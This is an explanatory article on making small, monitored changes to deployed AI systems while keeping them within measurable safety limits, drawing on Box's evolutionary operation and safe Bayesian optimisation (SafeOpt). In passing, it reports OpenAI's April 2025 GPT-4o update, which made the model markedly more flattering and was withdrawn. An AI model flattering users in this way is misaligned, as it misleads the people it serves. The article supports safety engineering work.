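# Making small changes to deployed AI systems while keeping them within safe limits

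## What can be changed in a deployed AI system, and the argument for small changes

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use together with everything that shapes its behaviour: its weights (the numbers it acquired in training), standing instructions, default settings, tools, filters and surrounding code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. In ChatGPT, the system the public uses, OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

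Operators, the companies and people who run deployed AI systems, change them continually, often without renaming them. Kaplan (2026) writes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a model that passes its safety tests on the day of release is "not necessarily the same model a month later". Some changes are large, such as a new model trained from scratch. Many are small, such as another round of training, a sentence added to the instructions, or a slightly lowered default setting. Operators need to know when a series of small changes will keep a system within limits they have good reason to call safe. Chemical engineers faced much the same problem in the 1950s, and the statistician George Box gave them a method for dealing with it.

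Here, a setting is anything in a system that its operator can deliberately change. A response is a measured result of the settings, such as a chemical plant's yield or a model's rate of harmful answers.

### Weights and training

Most current AI models are neural networks, layers of simple calculating units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two units. A training algorithm runs examples through the network and automatically adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. In the first stage, pre-training, developers use billions or trillions of examples and run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. An operator who wants to correct a model's manner or update its knowledge will usually avoid repeating pre-training. Post-training, a later stage that starts from the existing weights and adjusts how the model answers, costs less.

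Post-training has two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate worked examples, such as ideal answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the developers' software rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating, called the reward signal, may come from human judgements of which answer is better or from an automatic check, which works well for mathematics and computer code because a program can test whether the result is right.

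A company rarely relies on a single reward signal. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company listed some of the questions its signals try to capture: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It added that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the behaviour that comes out of training. In the simplest arrangement the total reward would be a weighted sum,

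R = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ,

where each r is the score from one signal and each a is the importance the developers give it. Adding one more term can change which answer earns the highest total, even if all the old terms stay as they were. The list of signals and their relative importance are therefore settings too, though they act on behaviour only by way of the weights.

OpenAI's account also describes how it builds updates to ChatGPT. It released GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in May 2024 and made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. Each update involved new post-training, for which staff tested many minor adjustments to the training process separately, then combined them into one updated model and evaluated it. For the April 2025 update, the candidate changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each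 had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI then ran evaluations, which are fixed sets of test tasks or questions, on the combined model. These covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, with separate evaluations for safety. Experts inside the company also spent time talking to the model. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, randomly assigning some users to the new version and others to the old to compare the two. An update like this is minor to an engineer who adjusted one reward signal, but larger to users because they receive all the adjustments at once.

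Businesses also fine-tune models for customer service, legal research or medical triage, and Kaplan notes that some developers train a model on its own filtered outputs.

### The settings around the weights

The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's first message in every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps supplies current information, for instance about Anthropic's products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time. The revisions do not apply to developers who use Claude through its API, and within the apps, chats with web search turned on use a different version of the prompt from some chats without it. The same model weights can therefore be used in several deployed systems at the same time.

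Editing a prompt requires no training, so operators use it for quick repairs. The blog post *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* (2025) describes many lines in Claude's system prompts as "hot-fixes". One new line in Claude Sonnet 4's prompt told the model never to open a reply by praising the user's question. The blogger argues that such a line is no longer needed once developers have trained the habit out of the next model. A prompt edit and a round of training can therefore serve the same purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) says the company used training, prompting, and a better display of the model's reasoning in the product to make a wordy model terser in Claude Code, its programming agent.

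Reasoning effort is a newer setting. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the operator or user can choose how much. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* distinguishes two choices that users tend to confuse. The choice of model determines which weights handle a request, and the effort level determines how much work Claude does on each turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, effort affects every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, including its reasoning, its final text and the commands it issues to tools. OpenAI's *gpt 6 astra* explains that developers using GPT-6 Astra can raise or lower the effort in the middle of a conversation.

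Most users keep the default setting even when they can change it. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. The company added notices and a selector to make the choice clear, but most users stayed at medium. Other operators shorten the reasoning to save money, and some deployments don't use it at all. Changing the effort level changes the system even though the weights stay the same, so an operator who tests a model at one level and releases it at another hasn't tested the system that users get.

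Tools and memory determine what a model can do and what information it has when it acts. Common examples are a web browser, access to a computer and a store of notes from earlier conversations. Developers use the term "scaffolding" for the code that connects these to the model. This code also controls how much of a long conversation the model sees. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, when a conversation has nearly filled the space the model can read at once, the software has the model write a summary, clears the conversation and starts again from the summary. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. In March 2026 Anthropic changed the code to drop old reasoning when a user came back after more than an hour away, which left the model with less information even though its weights had not changed.

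Filters are separate checks that detect and block harmful requests or answers. Making a filter stricter changes what reaches the user but not the model's own tendencies. A model can also get worse with little visible change for users if the filter catches most of the resulting harmful answers.

The last part that can be changed is the serving code, the software and hardware that carry a request to the model and return the answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated complaints that the agent had got worse. To narrow down the possible causes, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of code on or off, and began removing 80 more. The team found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results in evaluations. It also found a bug in the code that constrains the model's choice of tokens, which made the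 model change language mid-sentence in an estimated fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Engineers who maintain serving code can therefore change how a model behaves without intending to.

### The resemblance to a factory

Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, proposed that a factory should produce information on how to improve its product along with the product itself, and that plant staff should gather this information by making small, planned changes during normal production. Three features of factories made this attractive, and all three have counterparts in AI. First, production cannot stop for an experiment, and neither can a chat service that people use at every hour. Second, laboratory results do not carry over exactly. Engineers may develop a process in the laboratory and then in a pilot plant without finding the best settings for the full-scale plant. The *International AI Safety Report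 2026* similarly warns that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Third, a bad trial reaches customers. *Using Evolutionary Operation to Improve Yield in Biotechnological Processes* therefore states that a method for experimenting in full-scale production should have automatic safeguards against making unsatisfactory material. Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, points out that ordinary experimental designs require engineers to try extreme settings, which are very likely to produce unsaleable product. A company that tries an extreme version of a chatbot on its users cannot inspect the output and discard bad answers first, because users read the answers as the model writes them.

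### The argument for small steps

The case for changing a deployed system in small steps rests on five premises.

1. Operators can state the safe limits and measure whether a system is within them.
2. A small change in the settings makes only a small change in behaviour.
3. Operators can detect a harmful shift early.
4. Operators can limit how many people a change reaches, and can reverse it.
5. A series of safe steps ends somewhere safe.

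A safe limit is a number set for a measured behaviour, such as harmful answers to no more than one in a hundred requests of a certain kind. The safe operating envelope is the set of settings and conditions of use under which every safety-relevant behaviour stays within its limit. Measuring a behaviour enforces a limit only if the result can stop a release. In its 2025 account, OpenAI distinguished evaluations that could block a launch, most of which concerned direct harm by malicious users, from evaluations of matters such as deception, which it had used more to track overall progress.

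The claim that small changes have small effects has a standard mathematical form. Let x stand for the settings and f(x) for the average response. Then there is some number L such that, for any two nearby choices of settings x and x′,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

The response changes by at most L times the distance the settings move. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.4% of some class of requests and the limit is 1%, leaving a margin of 0.6 percentage points. If the operator keeps each step short enough to shift the rate by at most 0.1 points, no single step from there can cross the limit. To use this reasoning, an operator needs a value for L and a way to measure the distance between settings. For a reactor's temperature, that distance is measured in degrees. For a system prompt, one could count the words that differ, but it is far from obvious that words are the right unit. OpenAI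 expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be "fairly subtle", but began withdrawing it within days because the model had become markedly more flattering.

Early detection matters because nobody knows L exactly, but noise makes it difficult. Noise is the variation in a response that occurs when no setting has changed. For example, a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its users ask different things on Monday and on Saturday. Small steps keep a harmful shift within the margin, but they also make it harder to distinguish from noise.

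If a harmful shift gets through, the damage depends on how many people are exposed to it and for how long. Operators can release a change to a small share of users first and to more later, which is called a staged rollout. They can also return the system to an earlier version, which is called a rollback, but this cannot undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

Steps that are each small enough to be allowed can still add up to an unsafe change. In the example above, seven steps of 0.1 points in the wrong direction would take the rate from 0.4% to 1.1%, which is past the limit. An operator can guard against this by measuring the remaining margin against the same limit after every step and stopping when it runs out. Then, by induction, if the system starts inside the envelope and no step takes it out, it is still inside at the end.

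Some premises matter more in some cases than in others. If an edit to a prompt has a large effect, an operator who notices within the hour, with 1% of users exposed, may still prevent most of the harm. If monitoring is poor, safety depends much more on small changes having small effects. But every case needs a stated and measurable limit. Without one, the operator cannot calculate a margin, has no definition of a harmful shift to look for, and has no criterion for rolling a change back.

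## What a safe operating envelope is, and how its boundary can be learned

Once an operator has set limits, it can write the safe operating envelope as a set. Let x stand for the settings and let g₁(x), g₂(x), …, gₙ(x) be the safety responses, the average results that bear on safety. Each response gᵢ has a limit hᵢ below which it must not fall. The envelope is

S = { x : gᵢ(x) ≥ hᵢ for every i }.

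If high values of a response are bad, the operator can redefine it so that high values are good. For example, if the rate of harmful answers must stay at or below 1%, g is the share of harmless answers and h is 99%.

A setting has to meet all the limits at once. In the weighted sum of reward signals that developers use in training, a high score for helpfulness can make up for a low one for safety, but a setting that breaks one limit is outside the envelope however well it does on the others. The operator can't observe gᵢ directly and has only noisy measurements of it, so it has to learn where the boundary is, preferably without crossing it.

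### Operating limits in process plants and aircraft

Process engineers have long worked with written limits of this kind. In July 1990, after several major chemical disasters, OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, proposed a standard for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. Under OSHA's rule, plants must record safe upper and lower limits for things like a process's temperature, pressure, flow and composition, along with an evaluation of what happens if the process goes outside them.

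The safe range of one setting often depends on the value of another, so separate upper and lower limits for each setting, such as temperature and pressure, often don't match the true envelope. An aircraft's flight envelope, for example, is the set of combinations of airspeed, altitude and load factor (lift divided by weight) at which it can fly. As a jet climbs, the lowest speed at which it can stay in the air gets closer to the highest speed it can reach before the airflow starts to shake it. The two speeds almost meet near the jet's ceiling, in a region pilots call the coffin corner. A helicopter can hover safely high up, where the pilot has time to recover from an engine failure, but not at certain lower heights.

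A limit can also leave out a variable that matters. An aircraft's manoeuvring speed is the speed below which a pilot can move a control fully without risking structural damage. Many people thought this meant that no control movements below that speed could break the aircraft. After the destruction of American Airlines Flight 587, US regulators issued a rule to correct this misunderstanding, because several large control movements in succession can cause structural failure at any speed. The speed limit didn't account for the order of the pilot's actions. Limits that apply to each chatbot reply separately could similarly miss dangers that depend on the sequence of replies in a long conversation.

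### What the envelope is easily confused with

In flight-test programmes, engineers also use "flight envelope" for the part of an aircraft's capabilities that they have already demonstrated. This record of tried settings can differ from the safe set, because some tried settings may have turned out harmful and many untried ones are safe. Even a record of only safe trials doesn't cover new combinations of the same values. If a plant has run safely when hot at low pressure and when cool at high pressure, it may still be unsafe when hot at high pressure. Operators have to leave the tried settings to change anything, so they need an argument, based on those settings, that the new ones are safe.

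The conditions a system was designed for may differ from those in which it stays within its limits. A model built to answer billing questions in English may break a limit on some of those questions, or behave well in French. The definition of the envelope should still include conditions, because the same settings can give different results in different circumstances. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of automatic tuning methods, gives the example of a climate controller whose best settings depend on the outside temperature. If s stands for the conditions, the requirement becomes gᵢ(x, s) ≥ hᵢ, and the envelope contains pairs of settings and conditions.

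Closeness to an approved version shows how much a system has changed since the approval, but not how much margin the approved version had. If that version gave harmful answers to 0.95% of requests under a limit of 1%, a very small change could take it over the limit. Some systems also change abruptly at the boundary. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that multiplies its distance from a resting point by a fixed factor at each step. The distance shrinks towards zero if the factor is 0.9999, but if it is 1.0001 the distance grows without limit and reaches about 22,000 times its starting size after 100,000 steps. For the same reason, a regulator's advance approval of a range of changes is only as reliable as the evidence behind it.

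### Unmeasured harms, different users and changing users

The definition covers only the responses on the operator's list. Suppose a company measures dangerous instructions and leaks of private data but doesn't measure flattery. A version that flatters people into bad decisions then counts as inside the envelope. No method of learning the boundary will reveal the mistake, because they all start from the list. Adding a response to the list can shrink the envelope but never enlarge it. So an operator's working envelope is at least as large as the one it would draw if it measured every harm, and probably larger.

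A limit that depends on the user is harder to write down. The 0.4% rate of harmful answers in the earlier example is an average, which could combine a rate of 4.2% for a vulnerable group that sends 5% of the requests with 0.2% for everyone else. The operator could instead require gᵢ(x, s) ≥ hᵢ(s) for every kind of user s, with stricter limits for some than for others. If everybody gets the same version, its settings must satisfy all these limits at once, which may be impossible. Another option is to make the response a share of users. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives the example of the fraction of users whose signal exceeds a certain quality. That is easy to measure, but it allows bad results for the remaining users, which is tolerable for a weak signal but much less so for advice to someone in a crisis.

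An operator could also use different settings for different users. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that engineers have used a fairly simple method to tune systems safely as conditions change, working out the safe set for the current conditions only. This requires knowing the conditions before each trial, as a drone does when it can measure its payload. A chat service often doesn't know whether it is talking to a child.

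An unchanged model can also leave the envelope. Suppose a company tests a model with programmers, and it then becomes popular with teenagers who ask about dieting. The settings x are the same, but the conditions s have changed, and gᵢ(x, s) may have fallen below its limit. A definition of the envelope that includes conditions covers this case. Operators therefore have to repeat their measurements even in months when they release nothing.

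### SafeOpt

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings when only a few trials are practical and their results are noisy. It uses past trials to build a statistical model of the unknown response, then uses the model to choose the next trial. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that adds the requirement that no trial may break a safety limit. In SafeOpt's original form, the operator wants to maximise a single response, f(x), without ever trying a setting x where f(x) is below the safety limit h.

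SafeOpt needs a starting set of at least one setting that the operator already knows to be safe. Its statistical model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. After each trial the model gives, for every setting, an estimate of the response and an interval that should contain the true value. Call the lower end of this interval ℓ(x). The algorithm certifies a new setting x′ as safe if there is an already certified setting x such that

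ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the settings and L is the bound on the response's slope from the argument for small steps. The left-hand side is the worst value that x′ could have, given what the algorithm knows about x.

Within the certified set, the algorithm considers settings that might be the best and settings whose results might let it certify new ones. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval, updates the model and certifies again. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that looked only for high values among certified settings. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it did not test the poor but acceptable settings near the edge from which the set could have grown. An operator therefore has to run some trials close to the boundary to learn where it is, and in a live service some users will get those results.

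Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every trial respects the limit, and that after a finite number of trials the algorithm finds a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The operator chooses δ and ε. The proof assumes that

- every setting in the starting set really is safe;
- the response never has a slope steeper than L;
- the noise averages zero and stays within a known bound;
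- the operator knows an upper bound on the curve's norm, a number for how strongly the curve varies by the model's own standard of smoothness.

The notation also contains the assumption that f depends only on x. SafeOpt's certified set only grows, which is wrong if the response changes as users change. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes how to handle this by building the expected rate of change into the model or by discarding old measurements.

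The algorithm can safely reach a setting only through a chain of certified steps, so it will never find a better safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. The same holds for a redesigned system that would be safer than the current one but can't be reached by a series of small, safe changes.

In tests, the method performed roughly as the theory predicted. Sui and colleagues ran it on film ratings, with the average of all ratings as the limit, so the safe set differed from viewer to viewer. For a viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the limit, while an ordinary algorithm's fourth suggestion scored below it. Over longer runs, SafeOpt made unsafe suggestions only very rarely. The researchers also tested it on records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes is often painful,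 and got similar results. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) soon applied the algorithm to hardware, tuning a small drone's controller from settings that were already safe.

### A worked example

Suppose the current settings have a measured safety score of 10, give or take 1, and the minimum safe score is 6. The true score is then at least 9, which leaves a margin of 3. If the score can fall by at most 2 for each unit that the settings move, every setting within 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 units is safe.

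Suppose the operator tries a setting 1.5 units away and measures 9, give or take 1. The score there is at least 8, which leaves a margin of 2, so the operator can certify another unit in every direction. If the measurement had been 7, the worst case would be exactly 6, leaving no margin, and the operator could certify nothing new. A more precise first measurement would also have helped, since reducing its error from 1 to 0.5 would have extended the certified distance from 1.5 to 1.75 units.

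This calculation depends on the assumed maximum slope. If the true maximum is 5, only settings within 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 units are sure to be safe, and at 1.5 units the score could be as low as 1.5.

| Slope the operator assumes | True maximum slope | Distance certified | Lowest possible score at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |

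An operator in the second row may not notice the mistake for some time. The maximum slope is a worst case, and in most directions the score may fall slowly or even rise, so several good trials in a row are weak evidence that the assumed slope was right.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how assuming the wrong norm affects SafeOpt. They generated 100 artificial curves with a norm of 10 and ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each. When SafeOpt was given the correct norm, no run broke the limit, but 30% never got started. With a norm of 20, again no run broke the limit, but 68% never got started. With a norm of 2.5, 0.86% of runs broke the limit.

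That last figure is an average across curves, but SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for each curve separately. On the worst curve, 13.4% of runs broke the limit, although the researchers had set the permitted failure rate at 1%. An operator has only one system and can't know in advance whether it resembles the average curve or the worst one.

Instead of working out the norm, most users of these methods set the width of the model's intervals by a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations either side of the estimate. With this rule, Fiedler and colleagues found violations in 4% of runs, and in 29% of runs on the worst curve. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that most applications still use a constant chosen this way, which often invalidates the guarantee but may make the search usefully cautious. The review also cites Wischnewski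 and colleagues (2019), who reported safety violations after giving the statistical model the wrong settings.

Fiedler and colleagues dropped the norm and certified settings from a slope bound and a hard bound on the noise, as in the worked example. Their version had no violations, and almost every run got started. Its guarantee is also stronger, because it holds with certainty if the two bounds are right. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended the method to several safety responses, each with its own slope and noise bounds, and used it to tune the steering of a self-driving test car. The car never left the track or broke any other safety limit. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) concluded that nobody can currently ensure that a method is safe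 in practice if its safety depends on the norm.

An engineer can get a slope bound for a car from physics or a good simulation, but it is harder to see where one would come from for a chatbot. The noise bound is also a problem, because there is no useful hard limit on the error in a harmful-answer rate estimated from a sample. An unlucky sample of 1,000 conversations can miss every harmful one, so an AI operator would have to settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability.

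*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes one way to estimate the largest possible slope from data. The analyst draws random pairs of past observations, records the steepest slope among them, repeats this many times and fits a probability distribution to the results. A company with records of many past versions could try this. However, Fiedler and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that new data would have to come from trials that are already safe, and records of released versions also come mostly from the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues expect the response to be least smooth in unsafe regions. Slopes from the safe region could therefore be too low where the operator needs them.

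Their own method estimates the norm during the search by generating many random curves that fit the measurements so far and taking a value near the top of the range of their norms. In a test on 200 artificial curves, the estimate was too low for only two. On a curve with a true norm of 5, ordinary SafeOpt broke the limit when given a norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting when given 25, while the new method stayed safe and found it. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, used random curves that can include sudden jumps, so their method needs no separate slope or norm bound. They tuned a real pendulum this way without a violation. Both methods replace the old assumption with a new one, that the true response is the kind of curve the random generator produces. Some assumption of this sort seems unavoidable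 to me. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that nobody can certify any way of acting as safe without assuming something about the structure of the unknown system.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually meet this need by assuming they start with a well-calibrated model and a set of safe policies.

Setting the slope bound very high as a precaution can keep the certified region from ever reaching the true boundary. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) reports this result when the slope was overestimated for settings that are either on or off. Feature flags in serving code are settings of this type. The smallest possible step is to flip one flag, so if the assumed slope is too steep to allow even that, the operator can't make any change.

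Another approach allows some violations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which the operator chooses an acceptable rate of violations. The algorithm counts violations as they happen and shrinks the safe set when there are too many. This suits frequent, minor harms, such as unhelpful refusals, but is a poor fit for rare, severe ones because even the first violation may be disastrous.

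The number of settings also matters, because SafeOpt checks them on a grid, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical for more than about three at once. They tested their own gridless variant on up to ten. An AI operator could plausibly use such a method to set a filter's threshold or the relative importance of a few reward signals. A large model has billions of weights, so researchers have looked for other ways to certify a safe region for them.

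## Evolutionary operation: small planned changes during production

SafeOpt uses a bound on how sharply the response can change to choose what to try next. In evolutionary operation (EVOP), which George Box published 58 years earlier, plant staff rely on experience instead of such a bound to choose changes they expect to be too small to spoil the product. They repeat these changes and average the results until they can see which direction is better.

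Box gave this work to plant staff because a shortage of technical personnel was slowing improvements to industrial processes. Torczon and Trosset's *From Evolutionary Operation to Parallel Direct Search* traces EVOP to a more elaborate 1951 method by Box and K. B. Wilson, in which a statistician runs a planned experiment near the current conditions and fits an equation to the results. In EVOP, staff run the same kind of experiment but inspect the results directly instead of fitting an equation. The name comes from an analogy with natural selection. Rutten explains that the small changes correspond to genetic variation among offspring, and that the unfavourable variants disappear. Box and Norman Draper published a book on the method in 1969.

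Smart's *Using the Evolutionary Operation Method* stresses that EVOP is a permanent way of running a plant, unlike an experiment that ends when the engineers have their answer.

### Choosing the settings and the size of the changes

Staff first choose two or three settings, such as a reactor's temperature and how fast raw material enters it. Smart considers more than three impractical in most plants, and Bender, Douglass and Kramer recommend only one or two in *Evolutionary Operations*. Each extra setting doubles the number of combinations to run.

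For each setting, staff pick a low level slightly below the current value and a high level equally far above it. A two-level factorial design contains every combination of these levels. With two settings, the four combinations form the corners of a square on a graph, and the current conditions are the centre point. A cycle is one run through all five points, and a phase is the series of cycles leading up to a decision. Smart suggests three to six cycles per phase.

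The changes have to be small enough that the plant can still sell what it makes at every combination of settings. Smart's chemical engineering students vary the temperature of a laboratory gas scrubber by 13°C either way so that the effect is easy to see. Smart would expect about 5°C in a plant. But if an effect is proportional to the size of the change, halving the change halves the effect, and staff need four times as many cycles to see it as clearly.

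In *Using Evolutionary Operation to Improve Yield in Biotechnological Processes*, Kvist and Thyregod report that most full-scale trials in their industry change one setting at a time, because this keeps the outcome within requirements. They also call it very inefficient. A factorial design with two settings needs four batches, and each batch helps to measure both effects. Measuring both effects equally well one at a time would take six batches, two at the current conditions, two with the first setting changed and two with the second changed. With three settings, the comparison is eight batches against sixteen. Changing one setting at a time also can't show whether the best value of one setting depends on another, such as whether the best temperature depends on the feed rate.

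The order of the runs matters too. If the plant always ran the hot combinations in the afternoon, staff could mistake an effect of the time of day for an effect of temperature. The standard remedy is to randomise the order within each cycle. Smart admits this is difficult to organise in a working plant and suggests a different order in each cycle instead.

### Effects and their standard errors

Write y₀ for the average result at the centre and y₋₋, y₊₋, y₋₊ and y₊₊ for the averages at the corners, where the first sign gives the level of setting A and the second that of setting B. The main effect of a setting is the average result at its high level minus the average at its low level:

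A = ½(y₊₋ + y₊₊) − ½(y₋₋ + y₋₊)

B = ½(y₋₊ + y₊₊) − ½(y₋₋ + y₊₋)

The interaction measures how far the effect of one setting depends on the level of the other. It is half the difference between A's effect when B is high and A's effect when B is low, which works out as

AB = ½(y₋₋ + y₊₊) − ½(y₊₋ + y₋₊).

The centre point allows a check for curvature. If the response rose or fell in a straight line in every direction, the centre would equal the average of the corners, so staff calculate

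C = y₀ − ¼(y₋₋ + y₊₋ + y₋₊ + y₊₊).

A clearly positive C means that the response bends downwards away from the centre, as it does near a peak. A value near zero is less conclusive, because a downward bend along one setting can cancel an upward bend along the other.

Staff then have to judge which of these numbers stand out from the noise. Let s be the standard deviation of a single result when no setting has changed, and r the number of cycles. The average of r independent results has variance s²/r. Multiplying an average by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent averages add up, whether one adds the averages or subtracts them. A main effect combines four averages, each multiplied by ½, so its variance is

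4 × ¼ × s²/r = s²/r,

and its standard error, the square root of the variance, is s/√r. The interaction has the same standard error. For the curvature check, the centre contributes s²/r and each of the four corners contributes 1/16 of s²/r, so the standard error is

s√(1/r + 1/(4r)),

about 12% larger than for a main effect. With three settings there are eight corners, each multiplied by ¼ in a main effect. The variance is then 8 × 1/16 × s²/r, and the standard error is s/√(2r), the formula that Smart's students use.

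The usual rule is to take an effect seriously if it is more than two standard errors from zero. This would correspond to roughly 95% confidence if staff knew s exactly, but they have to estimate it from the variation between cycles. After the first cycle there is no such variation yet, so Bender and colleagues use an estimate from earlier work.

The rule is looser than it sounds because staff test four numbers in each phase. Even if neither setting had any effect, at least one number would pass in about 17% of phases. This mistake does little harm in a plant that wants more output, because it only moves production in a direction that makes no difference. Missing a real effect is more serious when the response concerns safety. A true effect of exactly two standard errors will fail the test half the time, and staff could then mistake a harmful direction for a neutral one.

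### The committee's decision

EVOP has no formula for what to do next, and Torczon and Trosset describe its rules as intentionally vague. According to Rutten, Box wanted a committee of plant personnel, managers and a statistician to decide, using their experience of the process as well as the numbers. *Identifying need for new factors in EVOP* reports that EVOP teams met daily or weekly. Bender and colleagues describe a prominent board in the plant where anyone interested could follow the results. At the end of a cycle, the committee has five main choices.

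- Move the centre. The committee can adopt the best corner as the new normal conditions, or make a few trial runs further along the promising direction and start again from the best of them.
- Widen the design. Levels that are further apart produce larger effects, which are easier to see, but the outer combinations are more likely to produce bad batches.
- Run more cycles at the same levels, which reduces the standard errors.
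- Swap a setting that seems to make no difference for one that might.
- Stop, if the committee sees no prospect of further improvement.

The same results can support different choices. If no effect stands out, the settings may not matter, the changes may be too small, or the plant may already be at its best, and only the last is a reason to stop. More than thirty years after Box's paper, Banerjee and Bhattacharyya proposed firmer rules, which Rutten summarises. By these rules, the plant has reached a maximum when neither main effect is significant but the centre is significantly better than the corners. If nothing is significant, including the curvature, they advise moving the search elsewhere. The rules do not specify how far to move.

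### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A plant makes a chemical whose purity averages 70.0%, with a batch-to-batch standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Staff try slightly lower and higher temperatures and feed rates for five cycles, or 25 batches.

| Temperature | Feed rate | Average purity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 70.0 |
| Low | Low | 69.2 |
| High | Low | 70.4 |
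| Low | High | 69.8 |
| High | High | 71.4 |

The two high-temperature corners average 70.9 and the two low-temperature corners 69.5, so the main effect of temperature is 1.4. The main effect of the feed rate is 70.6 − 69.8 = 0.8. Raising the temperature adds 1.2 points at the low feed rate and 1.6 at the high one. The interaction is half the difference between these, or 0.2.

With s = 1 and r = 5, the standard error of each effect is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so two standard errors are about 0.9. The temperature effect is well above this. The feed rate effect is just below it, with a plausible range from about −0.1 to 1.7. The interaction is well below it. The corners average 70.2, which makes the curvature C equal to −0.2. Two standard errors for C are 1.0, so there is no sign that the plant is near a peak.

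The committee has good evidence for a higher temperature but only weak evidence about the feed rate. A cautious committee would make the high temperature the new centre, leave the feed rate where it is, and test both again in a new phase. Purity should then be about 70.9%. That is 0.7 points above the old corner average, or half the main effect of 1.4, because the main effect compares the high temperature with the low one and the plant was running halfway between them. A committee that wanted to settle the feed rate first could run two more cycles. If the estimated effect stayed at 0.8, it would then exceed two standard errors, which are about 0.76 after seven cycles. Moving straight to the corner with high temperature and high feed rate is also defensible, because the plant has already made five batches there with the best average purity.

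The choice also affects how much of the next phase will lie outside the tested region. If the committee keeps the same spacing between levels, changing only the temperature will make two of the four new corners hotter than anything in the first phase, while centring the new square on the best corner will put three of the four outside the original square. Every move of the centre therefore assumes that the product will stay acceptable a little beyond the tested region. This is the second premise of the argument for small steps, and in EVOP the committee's experience supports it.

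The textbook *Statistical Methods for Quality Improvement* says, with "hopefully" in brackets, that EVOP causes no increase in the percentage of substandard units. The example shows why the hedge is needed. Suppose customers reject any batch below 68% purity, the noise follows a normal distribution, and the averages in the table are the true ones. At the current conditions, 2.3% of batches fail. At the worst corner, 11.5% fail, even though the average is still 1.2 points above the limit. Over the whole phase the failure rate is 3.6%, or about a third of one extra rejected batch in 25. A committee that looked only at the averages would have missed this increase. At the new centre the rate drops to 0.2%, so the plant soon makes up for the extra rejects.

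### The simplex variant

In 1962 Spendley, Hext and Himsworth proposed a version of EVOP that can run without a committee. They replaced the factorial design with a simplex, a figure with one more corner than there are settings, such as a triangle for two settings or a tetrahedron for three. Torczon and Trosset explain that the three statisticians wanted to complete each design as quickly as possible, and no smaller design is enough to estimate the slope in every direction. With three settings, a simplex needs four runs, compared with nine for a factorial design with a centre point.

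The procedure, as Rutten sets it out, is mechanical:

1. Run the process once at each corner and rank the results.
2. Drop the worst corner and replace it with its mirror image on the other side of the remaining ones. If w is the position of the worst corner, k the number of settings and Σc the sum of the positions of the corners that remain, the new corner is at (2/k)Σc − w.
3. Run the process at the new corner. The corner that was second worst before is the next to go, even if the new result is worse. Without this rule, a disappointing new corner would send the search straight back to the one it had just left.
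4. Repeat from step 2. Torbeck, a consulting statistician, gives the stopping rule as the point where no further improvement appears.

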